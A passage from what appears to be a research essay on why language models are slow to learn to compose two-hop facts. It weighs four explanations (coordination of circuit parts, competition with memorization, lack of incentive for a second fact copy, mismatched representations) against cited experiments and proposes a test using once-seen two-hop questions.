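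Pretrained models can also take a long time to learn to chain facts from a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of these people, and a question about one of the links. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion parameters reliably did better, although some showed early signs of the ability. Missing knowledge cannot explain this failure, because the prompt contained all the facts. But the failure does not show that the parts must form together, since ordinary text may give a model little practice with such questions. Some pretrained models can chain facts from a prompt, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Redwood Research's tests.

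### What the failed interventions leave open

Balesni and colleagues tried to train the first hop directly, but the first lookup never worked on the test questions. Their experiment therefore does not test the coordination argument, which implies that a working first lookup is not enough. It does show that rewarding a part on some questions does not guarantee that the part will work on others.

### Comparing four explanations

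Besides coordination and competition with memorization, two other explanations have support from earlier experiments. An ordinary transformer may have no incentive to store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers, or the second lookup may not recognize the bridge entity in the form that it receives. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Higher φ | Longer training | Shared layers | Bridge entity supplied by patching |
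|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Shorter delay if the new questions help the parts coincide | Eventual success, probably sudden | Shorter delay, because atomic facts train the layers that both hops use | No help until the second lookup works |
| Competition with memorization | Shorter delay, because memorizing becomes more costly | Eventual success on in-distribution questions | Shorter delay, because composing needs only one copy of each fact | Little effect on memorized answers at first, more later |
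| No incentive for a second copy | No help with unpractised second hops | No help with unpractised second hops | Removes the obstacle | No help, because the upper layers still lack the fact |
| Mismatched representations | Helps if the new questions give practice with the bridge entity | Helps only with suitable practice | May not be enough | Immediate success if the form and the layer are right |

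The results for φ favor competition as the main reason for the length of the delay on in-distribution questions. Wang, Yue and colleagues' patching results on training questions also support this, since the bridge entity's state had little effect on the answers at first and more later. Coordination alone gives no reason to expect the model to have another way of reaching the same answers.

Coordination and competition both predict the improvement that Fu and colleagues found with shared layers on the practised graph, so this result does not help to choose between the two explanations.

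Neither explains why ordinary transformers still fail on unpractised second hops after millions of steps. By then, the circuit works for practised facts, so its parts have already formed. The lack of an incentive to store a second copy explains the failure much better, and it also explains why a higher φ does not help. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, briefly training the upper layers on the missing facts greatly improved accuracy, although millions of steps of ordinary training had not.

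Mismatched representations are the best explanation when both hops can use the same facts but the model still fails. Fu and colleagues repaired such a failure without retraining by moving the hidden state for Hay closer to the embedding of its name. This could not have worked if the second lookup had not yet formed.

A more direct test of coordination would use stored facts but show the model each two-hop question only once. A graph with 2,000 entities and 200 facts about each has 400,000 atomic facts and 80 million possible two-hop questions, enough for over 150,000 batches of 512. The model could see the atomic facts repeatedly in separate batches until it learned them, but memorizing a two-hop answer would not help it later because the question would not appear again. If the model learned to compose facts long after it had learned the facts themselves, competition with memorized two-hop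 answers could not be the reason. If it learned to compose them quickly, the time needed to coordinate the parts would explain little of the delay in the original experiments.
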